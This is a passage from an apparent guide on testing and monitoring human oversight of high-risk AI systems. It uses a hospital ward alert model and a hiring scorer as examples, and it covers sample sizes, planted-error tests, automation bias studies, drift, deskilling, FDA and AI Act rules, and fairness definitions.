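The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. The ward system has two groups, nurses and technicians, so it would need at least 30 people.

The number 15 comes from a 2003 study by the usability researcher Laura Faulkner. She had 60 people with varying experience use the same software and noted the problems they ran into. She then drew 100 samples of each size from the results and counted how many of the known problems appeared in each sample.

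| Participants | Average share of problems found | Share found by the worst sample |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

Fifteen participants is a sensible compromise on this evidence, because testing 30 finds only about 2 percent more of the problems. But the evidence comes from one piece of software, and "all problems" means only those that 60 people revealed. The FDA warns that the chance of finding a problem varies with the user and the problem, and that some devices need more participants.

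Rare problems are easy to miss. If a problem affects a share *p* of users, the probability that at least one of 15 participants encounters it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^15. This probability is 96 percent for a problem that affects one user in five, 79 percent for one in ten, 54 percent for one in twenty and 14 percent for one in a hundred.

A small test in which every nurse succeeds can leave a high failure rate possible. If 15 nurses each see one wrong score and the true failure rate is 18 percent, all 15 will catch the error about 5 percent of the time, because 0.82^15 is about 0.05. After such a result, the provider can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than 18 percent of nurses would fail. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5 percent, it needs to test 59 nurses with no failures, or 93 with one failure. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, it needs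 299 with no failures.

This weakness matters less for an infusion pump, because the manufacturer can redesign the keypad that caused an error. The ward system's provider cannot remove every model error, so its risk analysis has to include an estimate of how many the staff will catch. The earlier example assumed they would catch four of every six missed patients. If 10 of 15 nurses caught a planted error in a test, that would be the same rate, but the true rate could be anywhere from 38 to 88 percent.

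### Planting wrong outputs

A provider can measure the catch rate by giving overseers outputs it knows to be wrong and counting how many they accept. The test should use past records or invented patients so that nobody is harmed. For the ward system, it could go as follows.

1. The provider writes down what it needs to show, for example that nurses accept no more than 30 percent of the wrong outputs they have the information to catch. It also fixes the number of participants and the method of analysis, so that it cannot redefine success afterwards.
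2. It collects wrong outputs from the model's real mistakes. If it simply reversed correct scores at random, many of the errors would be absurd and easy to spot. The set should include false alerts, low scores for patients whose oxygen is falling and scores based on old data. Clinicians who have not seen the scores decide what the right response to each patient would have been.
3. It recruits nurses from several hospitals, gives them the usual half-day of training and waits a few days. They know that the system can be wrong, as any user should, but not how many errors the test contains.
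4. It assigns half the nurses at random to use the system. The other half judge the same patients from their charts alone.
5. It recreates the desk, with telephone calls, requests for beds and some sessions at night.
6. It records how many wrong outputs the nurses accept and how many right ones they reject. It also times their responses, since delay can harm these patients.
7. It interviews the nurses about their mistakes, improves the design and repeats the test with new nurses and new errors.

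Both measures in step 6 are necessary because a nurse who rejected everything would catch every error. The provider should also record doubts that lead to no action. A nurse who thinks a score looks odd but does not call the ward has noticed the error without preventing the harm.

The nurses who work without the system show how much of the harm the AI causes. Suppose that, among patients with wrong scores, nurses who see the scores misjudge 45 percent and nurses who do not see them misjudge 25 percent. The wrong scores then account for 20 percentage points of the errors, not 45. Suppose also that, among patients with right scores, nurses misjudge 10 percent with the system and 30 percent without it, a gain of 20 points. If a share *q* of all scores is wrong, the overall effect is:

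> net benefit = (1 − *q*) × gain from right scores − *q* × harm from wrong scores

The system improves nurses' judgments by 16 points when 10 percent of its scores are wrong, but makes no difference when half are wrong. A test usually contains a higher share of errors than the ward would, so the provider should calculate the benefit from the ward's actual error rate rather than quote the overall accuracy in the test.

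The same nurses can also work both with and without the system, which requires fewer people. Half of them should then start with it and half without it, because if everyone follows the same order, anything else that changes between the sessions can look like an effect of the system. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used a fixed order, in which Swedish radiologists assessed mammograms first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it.

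### How rare the errors should be

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also used equal numbers of cancers and healthy cases, whereas cancer is rare in ordinary screening. Researchers often do this because it produces more data from each reader. But Wolfe's searches of cluttered images showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare, and this low-prevalence effect also occurs among professionals. In 2013, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe reported that radiologists missed 30 percent of known cancers when the images were slipped into the normal workload of a breast screening practice. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed only 12 percent.

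Wrong outputs are common among the ward system's alerts and rare among its other scores. At the high threshold, about 119 of the day's 155 alerts are false. Of the other 11,845 scores, only 24, or about one in 490, belong to deteriorating patients.

The provider can therefore test alerts at a realistic rate. In a six-hour session, a nurse would receive about 39 alerts, roughly 9 of them correct. The main danger is that she dismisses some of the correct ones. Low scores are much harder to test. A nurse who reviewed 20 of them an hour would meet a wrong score about once in 25 hours, so she could not judge 20 such errors in one session.

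One solution is to show each nurse a single wrong low score, late in a long session. The driving experiment by Victor and colleagues worked this way, with one failure per driver after half an hour of faultless automation. One wrong score among 120 is still about four times as common as on the ward, but far more realistic than one in three. The provider would need many nurses, because each gives only one result. It could run a separate session with frequent errors to learn why nurses miss them. If nurses catch 80 percent of errors when they are frequent and 50 percent when they are rare, the risk analysis should assume they catch 50 percent at most. The rate on the ward may be lower, because people who know they are in a test tend to be more careful.

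### Why 300 judgments are not 300 results

When errors can be frequent, the provider may want to show each nurse many of them. If 15 nurses each see 20 planted errors, the provider has 300 judgments, but some nurses trust the system more than others, so one nurse's judgments tend to resemble each other. Statisticians describe the resemblance with a within-person correlation, ρ. It is 0 if a nurse's response to one error is no guide to her response to the next, and 1 if each nurse accepts either all the errors or none. The number of independent results to which the judgments are equivalent is:

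> effective sample = (people × errors each) ÷ [1 + (errors each − 1) × ρ]

With ρ at 0.2, the 300 judgments provide about as much information as 62 independent ones (300 ÷ 4.8). If the nurses accept 30 percent of the errors, the margin of uncertainty is about 11 percentage points either way, compared with 5 if all 300 judgments were independent.

Showing each nurse more errors helps very little, because 15 nurses can never provide more than 75 independent results at this correlation. If 60 nurses see five errors each, the provider still collects 300 judgments, but they are now equivalent to about 167 independent results.

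The formula also gives the number of nurses needed for the comparison with the unaided group. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 45 and 25 percent, the provider needs about 85 independent results in each group. That takes 24 nurses per group if each judges ten patients with wrong scores. With 20 such patients each, it still takes 21 nurses per group.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, which the provider can replace with an estimate from a pilot test. If every nurse sees the same 20 errors, the result may depend on those errors being unusually easy to detect, so it is better to draw different sets from a larger pool. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) similarly warns that treating several observations of one patient as independent produces confidence intervals that are too narrow.

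### What experiments on automation bias have found

The best-known experiment to test doctors with planted errors is a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

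| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is strong evidence that expertise reduces automation bias without removing it. It doesn't show how much the wrong suggestions worsened readers' results, because every reader received a suggestion for every image. Some of the gap between results with right and wrong suggestions comes from the right ones helping. Three in ten suggestions were wrong, which is probably more than a hospital would tolerate from a real product.

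A later study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did compare readings with and without AI, using nine readers and 20 brain scans. Some scans had an AI mark on a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers rated 63 percent of these scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23 percent with the false marks. The figure fell from 60 to 47 percent for moderately experienced readers and did not change for very experienced ones. But each percentage comes from 30 readings, probably by only three people, so the study is weak evidence that false marks don't sway very experienced readers.

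Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint from August 2025, describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six invented cases and could consult advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group received correct advice, and the other received advice containing serious errors planted by the researchers. The medical research digest NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of participants consulted the advice and that the group with flawed advice reasoned significantly worse. The newsletter AI-Rx gives an average score of 84.9 percent with correct advice and about 14 points less with flawed advice.

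If the errors affected only the doctors who looked at the advice, those doctors lost about 20 points. This trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the level without AI.

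Seniority may help more than a course does. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised simulation from 2026, gave written breast-imaging cases to 20 trainee radiologists at two levels of training. The more senior trainees had about a tenth of the juniors' odds of automation bias. The researchers correctly grouped each person's answers in their analysis, but they say larger studies need to confirm such a big difference.

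Most of these experiments used images or written cases, without the interruptions of real work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* makes the same observation about earlier randomised studies of language models, and instead tested an AI that offered spoken suggestions during a simulated consultation. Wekenborg, Gilbert and Kather (2025), in *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory*, argue that laboratory findings often fail to carry over to clinical work. They propose monitoring staff on the job with smartwatches and short questionnaires. This could reveal stress and overload, but a provider would still need cases with known errors to find out whether staff catch them.

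### When the AI is better than its overseer

An overseer can also do harm by overruling an AI that is right. In a 2024 trial recounted in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could use a language model scored 76 percent and those who could not scored 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. According to *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, a later trial found that AI helped doctors make treatment decisions, but doctors using it still did no better than the AI alone. Both trials used models that are now well out of date, and the gap may be wider with current ones.

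The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues measured the same pattern. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Later work on healthcare agrees only in part. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that 86 percent reported positive results. They caution against reading this as a measure of effectiveness, because "positive" could mean greater accuracy, time saved or users liking the system, and few studies tracked patient outcomes. They also cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which people and AI together rarely achieved full complementarity, which means performing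 better than either alone.

A provider that promises synergy should therefore compare three results: nurses alone, the model alone, and nurses with the model. In Strong and colleagues' review, 67 diagnostic studies compared people with and without AI, but only 36 of them also reported how the AI did alone. The provider should also measure what nurses do, not how much they say they trust the system. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 relied mainly on people's own reports.

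Even if the model alone makes fewer mistakes than nurses using the model, removing the nurses would not necessarily be an improvement. They may be catching the few errors that would kill a patient while wrongly rejecting many correct scores in cases where doing so causes little harm. The provider should weight each kind of mistake by the harm it causes before comparing the totals.

### Checklists or experiments

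All this is expensive, and Article 14 does not explicitly require providers to do it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways compliance checking could develop. Auditors could use a checklist that covers, for example, whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has been made aware of automation bias. Or providers could run studies to see whether overseers detect wrong outputs and correctly override them.

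Checklists are cheap, and a small company can complete one without hiring a psychologist. But Langer and colleagues warn that a system could pass even if its oversight is ineffective. They also doubt that anyone could write a complete list, since it might need items on everything from overseers' skills to the maximum length of a shift. Without concrete standards, a provider could justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

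Empirical tests measure effectiveness more directly, but they need specialists, time and participants. With 24 nurses in each group, six-hour sessions would take 288 hours of nurses' time before anyone analysed the data. The results may not apply elsewhere. The FDA normally expects participants in validation tests to live in the United States, because clinical practice and units of measurement differ between countries. A provider that tested the ward system in Germany might likewise have to show that the results also apply in Italy. It is also unclear how often to repeat a test when the software or staff change. For requirements such as fairness, people may not even agree which outputs are wrong.

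Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and empirical tests, for instance by adding a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can also give a clear result that is misleading. The 44 doctors in the GPT-4o trial had taken a 20-hour course, so an auditor could have ticked the item on training, yet the planted errors still lowered their scores. It is better to use checklists for things an auditor can inspect, such as whether the stop button exists, and tests for claims about what people will do. The draft European standard on human oversight includes a clause on testing for automation bias, which is consistent with this approach.

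The FDA also favours testing in its draft AI guidance. It asks manufacturers to consider the performance of the "human-device team", in particular whether users with the device do at least as well as users without it or with another device. The closer a device comes to working autonomously, the more the model's own performance matters. For software that helps doctors interpret images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, in which doctors assess the same cases with and without AI. The FDA recognises that users may be unable to check a complex model's recommendations themselves. For more complex devices, it suggests a clinical feasibility study that records how users interpreted the outputs and what they did next.

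The average result of a reader study can still hide over-reliance. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, describes a study in which 15 doctors assessed 900 breast lesions on ultrasound. With AI, their average AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.87. The improvement is real, but the average does not show how often doctors abandoned a correct judgment to follow a wrong output. A provider can use the same data to find this out by analysing the cases with wrong outputs separately.

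The guidance is not yet final. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA made finishing it a priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The agency has already issued final guidance on when manufacturers should submit human factors evidence, announced in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (Federal Register, 2026). According to *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026), a submission for a device with critical tasks may still not need validation test data, depending on how long people have safely used similar interfaces, how complex the interface is and how adequate the existing risk controls are. The ward system would have difficulty claiming this exemption because it has critical tasks and its interface has little record of safe use by nurses.

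A provider with a small budget can still learn a lot, because showing that oversight fails takes far fewer people than showing that it works. If 10 of the first 15 nurses accept an obviously wrong score, the true rate of acceptance is almost certainly above 38 percent. The provider can stop there, change the design, and save the larger test for a version that has a chance of passing.

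## Keeping oversight effective after updates, drift and long use

A system that passes its test with nurses may not stay safe, because the model, the patients and the nurses all change afterwards. The established methods largely treat validation as a one-time event. A device manufacturer freezes the interface, tests it, sells it and then controls any change to it, much as a plant approves and records changes to its alarms. The NRC goes further than most by making human performance monitoring the last element of NUREG-0711, in which the plant checks that the conclusions of its validation test still hold years later.

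Change control works well when engineers can see a relevant change. If a manufacturer moves a button, somebody will ask whether users can still find it. Retraining a model can change which scores users should trust without changing any button or label. Pilots of the 737 MAX had a similar problem because the cockpit was familiar but the software behind it was new.

### When a more accurate model makes the team worse

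After some months of using a system, a nurse may have learned that its high scores just after surgery are usually false and that its scores for elderly patients are usually right. An update can make this knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust a system's predictions for elderly patients. The developer then replaces the model, which was 95 percent accurate, with one that is 98 percent accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and follows some of the wrong advice.

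In a game designed to test the idea, online workers judged 150 objects with advice from an AI called Marvin, which was right 80 percent of the time. Accepting the advice earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could also have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. Always accepting also earned nothing on average, so the only way to make money was to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 percent. Workers did better if the update introduced no new errors. When it introduced new ones, they did worse than workers who kept the old, less accurate version, because they had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again.

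The game made the effect easy to produce because the workers could not judge the objects themselves, whereas a nurse can read a chart. But the workers learned after every object whether Marvin had been right. A nurse may never find out that a low score was wrong, so her outdated trust could last much longer.

Bansal and colleagues measure the problem with a compatibility score:

> compatibility = cases that both models get right ÷ cases that the old model got right

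Suppose an old and a new ward model each find 36 of the day's 60 deteriorating patients, but 12 of the new model's 36 are patients the old one would have missed. Sensitivity is unchanged, but the new model finds only 24 of the 36 patients the old one found, so compatibility for these patients is 67 percent. In one of the researchers' simulations, increasing the training data from 200 records to 5,000 raised the AUROC of a model predicting deaths in hospital from 0.68 to 0.77, but compatibility was only 40 percent. Most updates involve a smaller change than this. Developers can add a penalty for new errors during training, and the simulations suggest that this can improve compatibility with little loss of accuracy, up to a point.

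Later research suggests that users often cannot tell when a model has changed. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) had people identify faces in historical photographs using search results from either a 2017 or a 2021 face-recognition model, without telling them which. Participants had difficulty noticing a switch, although which model they used affected their behaviour and performance.

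A notice that the model has changed may not be enough, because people tend to assume that an update is an improvement. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, asked participants to correct the moves of a software agent in a simple grid game, and warned them that the resulting updates could make it better or worse. Participants who saw the old and new versions side by side in the situation where their results differed most were better at judging whether an update had helped. Examples from the original situation or a random one were less useful.

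The ward provider could do the same by running last month's patient records through the old and new models, then showing nurses the patients whose scores changed most and what happened to them. The examples should include patients for whom the new model is worse. A new use needs the same care. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) points out that people may carry high expectations of an AI into a substantially different task, so nurses who trust the scores on general wards may trust them too readily on a maternity ward.

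### Drift on the ward

A model's performance can also worsen when the model itself has not changed. Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in what those data mean, that alters its performance. For example, a new laboratory analyser that reads slightly high changes the data. If the hospital starts giving oxygen earlier, the readings may look the same, but a normal oxygen level no longer shows that the patient is breathing well unaided.

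Suppose drift lowers the ward model's specificity at the high threshold from 99 to 97 percent, while sensitivity stays at 60 percent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts a day | 36 | 36 |
| False alerts a day | About 119 | About 358 |
| All alerts a day | About 155 | About 394 |
| Share correct | 23% | 9% |
| Alerts an hour | 6.5 | 16.4 |

The fall of two percentage points triples the false alerts, because 3 percent of healthy scores now trigger one instead of 1 percent. A nurse who can handle ten alerts an hour falls behind by more than six every hour and leaves about 77 unopened at the end of a twelve-hour shift. The model still flags the same 36 patients, but some of their alerts are now waiting in that queue.

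Staff would notice this kind of drift within a day. They would probably not notice a fall in sensitivity from 60 to 50 percent, which would leave six more patients a day without an alert. Daily alerts would drop only from 155 to 149, well within ordinary variation.

### Five signs to monitor

The provider can design the system to record how nurses use it, and agree with the hospital on who will review the records. The table lists five measures.

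| Measure | What a change may reveal | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per shift | More false alerts, a faulty feed or sicker patients | Which of these is the cause, or how many patients the model misses |
| Unreviewed alerts | More work than the nurse can do | Whether she read the alerts she closed |
| Time spent per case | Decisions too quick for anyone to have read the chart | Whether a long pause was thought or a telephone call |
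| Override rate | A change in the model or in the nurses' trust | Whether the overrides were right |
| Agreement on planted cases | Whether nurses still catch known kinds of error | How they handle errors nobody thought to plant |

The override rate is the easiest of these to misread. A low rate may mean that the model is good or that the overseer is inattentive, and the rate alone doesn't show which. It is more useful when compared with the model's error rate. Before the drift, 77 percent of the ward's alerts were false, so a nurse who judged every alert correctly would dismiss 77 percent. After the drift, she would dismiss 91 percent. If nurses still dismiss 77 percent, they are acting on about 91 alerts a day, of which at most 36 are correct. They are then sending colleagues to at least 55 patients a day who do not need them, even though the steady override rate looks reassuring.

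Overrides in the other direction, where the nurse calls a ward about a patient whose score is low, should be counted separately. If these calls stop altogether, either the model now misses very few sick patients or nobody is looking for the ones it misses.

Planted cases can help show which explanation is right. They bring the planted-error test into daily work, as airport security already does with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. On the ward, the system could add one stored case to the low scores that the nurse reviews each shift. It should reveal that the case is a test as soon as she decides, before she calls anyone. With two shifts a day, the hospital would collect about 60 results a month. If nurses caught 42 of the 60 errors, the true detection rate would probably lie between 57 and 80 percent. The range may be somewhat wider because one nurse's answers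 resemble each other. This estimate is precise enough to detect a large decline across the desk, but each nurse would see only about five cases, too few to judge her individually.

None of the five measures counts the real patients whom the model missed. To count them, somebody has to review patients who died or went to intensive care unexpectedly and check whether an alert came first. The results arrive late and leave out missed patients whom ward staff rescued in time, but they are the most direct evidence of a fall in sensitivity.

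The provider and hospital should decide in advance what will make them act. For example, more than 200 alerts a day for two days could trigger a check of the data feeds, and a catch rate below the figure in the risk analysis could trigger a new test with users. The hospital should also avoid using the records to discipline staff, because a nurse who knows her manager checks the time she spends on each case can leave the chart open without reading it.

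### Do people lose the skills they no longer use?

Long use may also change what overseers can do without the system. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after.

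The fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the AI may not have caused all of it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubted that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that adjusting for age and sex did not capture. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy, arguably the more important figure, did not change.

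A prospective Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). In the trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using AI, with AI and after its removal. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in each phase.

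| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with AI was statistically significant. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once people stop using the system, which would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. But some of the inexperienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

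The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical skill loss only in the Polish study. This is too little to assume that the ward nurses will lose their judgement, but enough to justify checking. Skill loss could also distort a provider's tests. If nurses who normally use the system get worse at working without it, using them as the comparison group will make the system look more helpful than it is. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that this happened in some earlier colonoscopy trials. The provider should therefore include nurses who have never used the system.

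Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, that moving effort from one skill to another is not harmful in itself but becomes unsafe when an institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs if the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI off.

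Airlines already do something similar. American rules require an airline pilot to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Since 2019 they have also required simulator training in manual tasks, including flying slowly and coping with unreliable airspeed readings. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand during normal flights when conditions were suitable. After the Asiana crash, the NTSB recommended that the airline provide more manual flying in training and on ordinary flights.

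Turning off the ward system for practice would withhold alerts from real patients, so simulation is the better choice if the alerts are known to help. Every few months, nurses could assess past patients from their stored charts without seeing the system's scores. The ward nurses need this practice as much as the desk nurse does, because the system's safe state depends on them checking patients by hand when it stops.

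### What the AI Act requires after the sale

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. The provider must follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's lifetime, and must use the data to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements. These include Article 14 on human oversight, so a plan that tracks only the model's accuracy omits part of what the provider has to evaluate. The hospital, as deployer, will hold much of the evidence. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the instructions for use and, where relevant, to inform the provider. The provider should therefore specify in those instructions which measures it needs.

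The original Act required the Commission to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan. The 2025 Digital Omnibus proposal included removing the prescribed template, according to the Council of the EU. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists a voluntary template among the Commission's planned guidance. The monitoring duty starts before the requirements it is meant to check. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 as the date on which Article 72 began to apply, but Article 14 and the other requirements apply only from December 2027 or August 2028.

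A provider must repeat its conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Retraining a model could qualify even if the screen stays the same, because overseers may then trust wrong scores and no longer oversee the system effectively. No court has decided how far oversight must deteriorate before compliance is "affected", and guidelines on substantial modification are still only planned.

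Drift in the patients or their data does not trigger a new assessment, however badly performance suffers, because the system itself has not changed. Only monitoring will reveal it. Under Article 25, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that retrained the ward model itself, outside the provider's plan, could therefore become the provider.

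### Deciding when to retest with users

Planned changes fall outside the definition of substantial modification, which gives providers a reason to plan them carefully. The FDA's predetermined change control plan is a detailed model for this. A manufacturer submits the plan with its device, and if the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan describes the changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The August 2025 edition keeps these three parts.

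One of the FDA's hypothetical examples closely resembles the ward system. In it, software monitors intensive care patients and raises an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the software to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity does not fall more than a fixed margin below the original version's. If the new model meets this condition, the manufacturer updates the labelling, tells users and releases the model. If the manufacturer also wants to claim that the model can predict instability, it must submit a new application, because the plan did not cover that claim.

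The FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original as well as with the previous one. Otherwise, small losses can add up. Five updates that each lowered sensitivity by 2 percentage points would take the ward model from 60 to 50 percent, although each might pass a comparison with the version before it.

Both criteria in the example concern the model, which is a weakness because a new version could meet them and still miss different patients from the ones nurses have learned to watch. The guidance has manufacturers consider whether testing on stored data is enough or users need to interact with the modified device, but manufacturers must work out the answer themselves. A provider could write rules like these into its plan.

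| Change | Test before release |
|---|---|
| A software fix that alters no scores or displays | Ordinary software tests |
| A retrained model with few new errors and a similar alert rate | Replay of stored records; examples for nurses of what changed |
| A retrained model with new errors in a group whose scores nurses trust | Planted-error test with nurses who know the old version |
| A new threshold or alert rate | Replay of stored records; new check of queues and response times |
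| A new screen or a new meaning for the score | New summative evaluation of the affected tasks |
| A new patient group or purpose | New risk analysis, user tests and, where the law requires it, assessment |

For a retrained model, the test must include nurses who know the old version, because new recruits have no habits from it to unlearn. The FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has a plan for returning to the previous version if an update goes wrong. The provider should have one, but nurses who have adapted to the new model will have to adjust again, and they will need to know which patients' scores have changed.

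## Adapting the methods to decisions about people and to systems that write or act

The ward system is a fairly easy case for human factors methods because it produces one number per patient, and the staff usually know within a day or two who was deteriorating. Many other high-risk systems are harder to test. Software that screens job applicants or benefit claims can violate people's rights without injuring anyone, and often nobody can say which decisions were right. A system that writes text or carries out tasks can produce more outputs than any analyst could list.

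A hypothetical retailer has both problems. It receives 2,000 applications for store manager jobs, half from women and half from men. An AI system scores each application from 0 to 100 and proposes to shortlist everyone who scores at least 60. A recruiter acts as the overseer and confirms or changes each proposal. The system proposes to shortlist 300 men and 220 women.

### A hiring case in the use-risk analysis

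The provider's analysts might write this scenario:

> At half past four, with 40 applications left to check that day, the recruiter opens one from a woman who spent three years caring for a child. The system has scored it 58 and gives "gap in recent experience" as the main reason. The recruiter finds the reason plausible and confirms the rejection.

The table compares their entries for this scenario with those for a dismissed alert on the ward.

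| Entry | Dismissed alert on the ward | Confirmed rejection in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether the alert is credible | Decide whether to accept the proposed rejection |
| Use error | Dismissing a correct alert | Cannot be filled: nobody knows whether she belonged on the shortlist |
| Likely cause | The chart is six hours old | The reason on the screen sounds sensible, and time is short |
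| Harm | Late treatment | Cannot be filled under ISO 14971's definition |
| Severity | Intensive care or death | Cannot be filled: no agreed scale |
| Probability | Wrongly dismissed alerts as a share of correct ones | Cannot be filled for one applicant; can be estimated for a group |
| What the overseer could notice | Abnormal vital signs beside the score | Nothing in this one application |
| Control | Show current vital signs | Stop the model from penalising career gaps; compare women's and men's results |

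ISO 14971 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, so a lost interview does not count. The provider can widen the definition, and Article 9 of the AI Act requires it to analyse risks to fundamental rights anyway. Severity is harder to rate, because a scale that runs from minor injury to death has no level for discrimination. Losing one interview may be a small setback for the woman, but rejecting women more often than equally good men may be unlawful even if every rejected woman soon finds another job.

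Widening a definition does not help with the use error. Two experienced recruiters might disagree about the woman who scored 58, and the retailer will never see how she would have done the job. In what statisticians call the selective labels problem, an employer sees the work only of people it hires, just as a bank sees repayments only from people it lends to. The provider can therefore count the recruits who turned out badly but not the rejected applicants who would have done well.

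In both nursing and recruitment, the person harmed is not the user, but a recruiter hears nothing more about the people she rejects, while a nurse may learn by morning that a patient she overlooked is in intensive care. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that "human in the loop" is a misleading name for someone who checks decisions, because decision systems usually lack the control loop found in robotics, which carries information from sensors to a controller and instructions back to the machine.

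The ordinary methods still work for mistakes that nobody disputes. If the system misread a date and turned a gap of three months into one of three years, a reviewer who confirms the rejection makes a use error, because the correct dates are in the application. The provider can display the dates beside the score and plant such mistakes in a test, as on the ward. It needs a different method for scores that rest on correct facts but may be unfair.

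### When definitions of fairness conflict

An overseer can't correct unfair scores without knowing which definition of fairness to apply, and reasonable definitions can conflict. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people as higher risk nearly twice as often as white people. Its developer replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups.

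Both claims can be true. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that the rates already used for the ward alerts are tied together:

> share of harmless people flagged = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − positive predictive value) ÷ positive predictive value] × sensitivity

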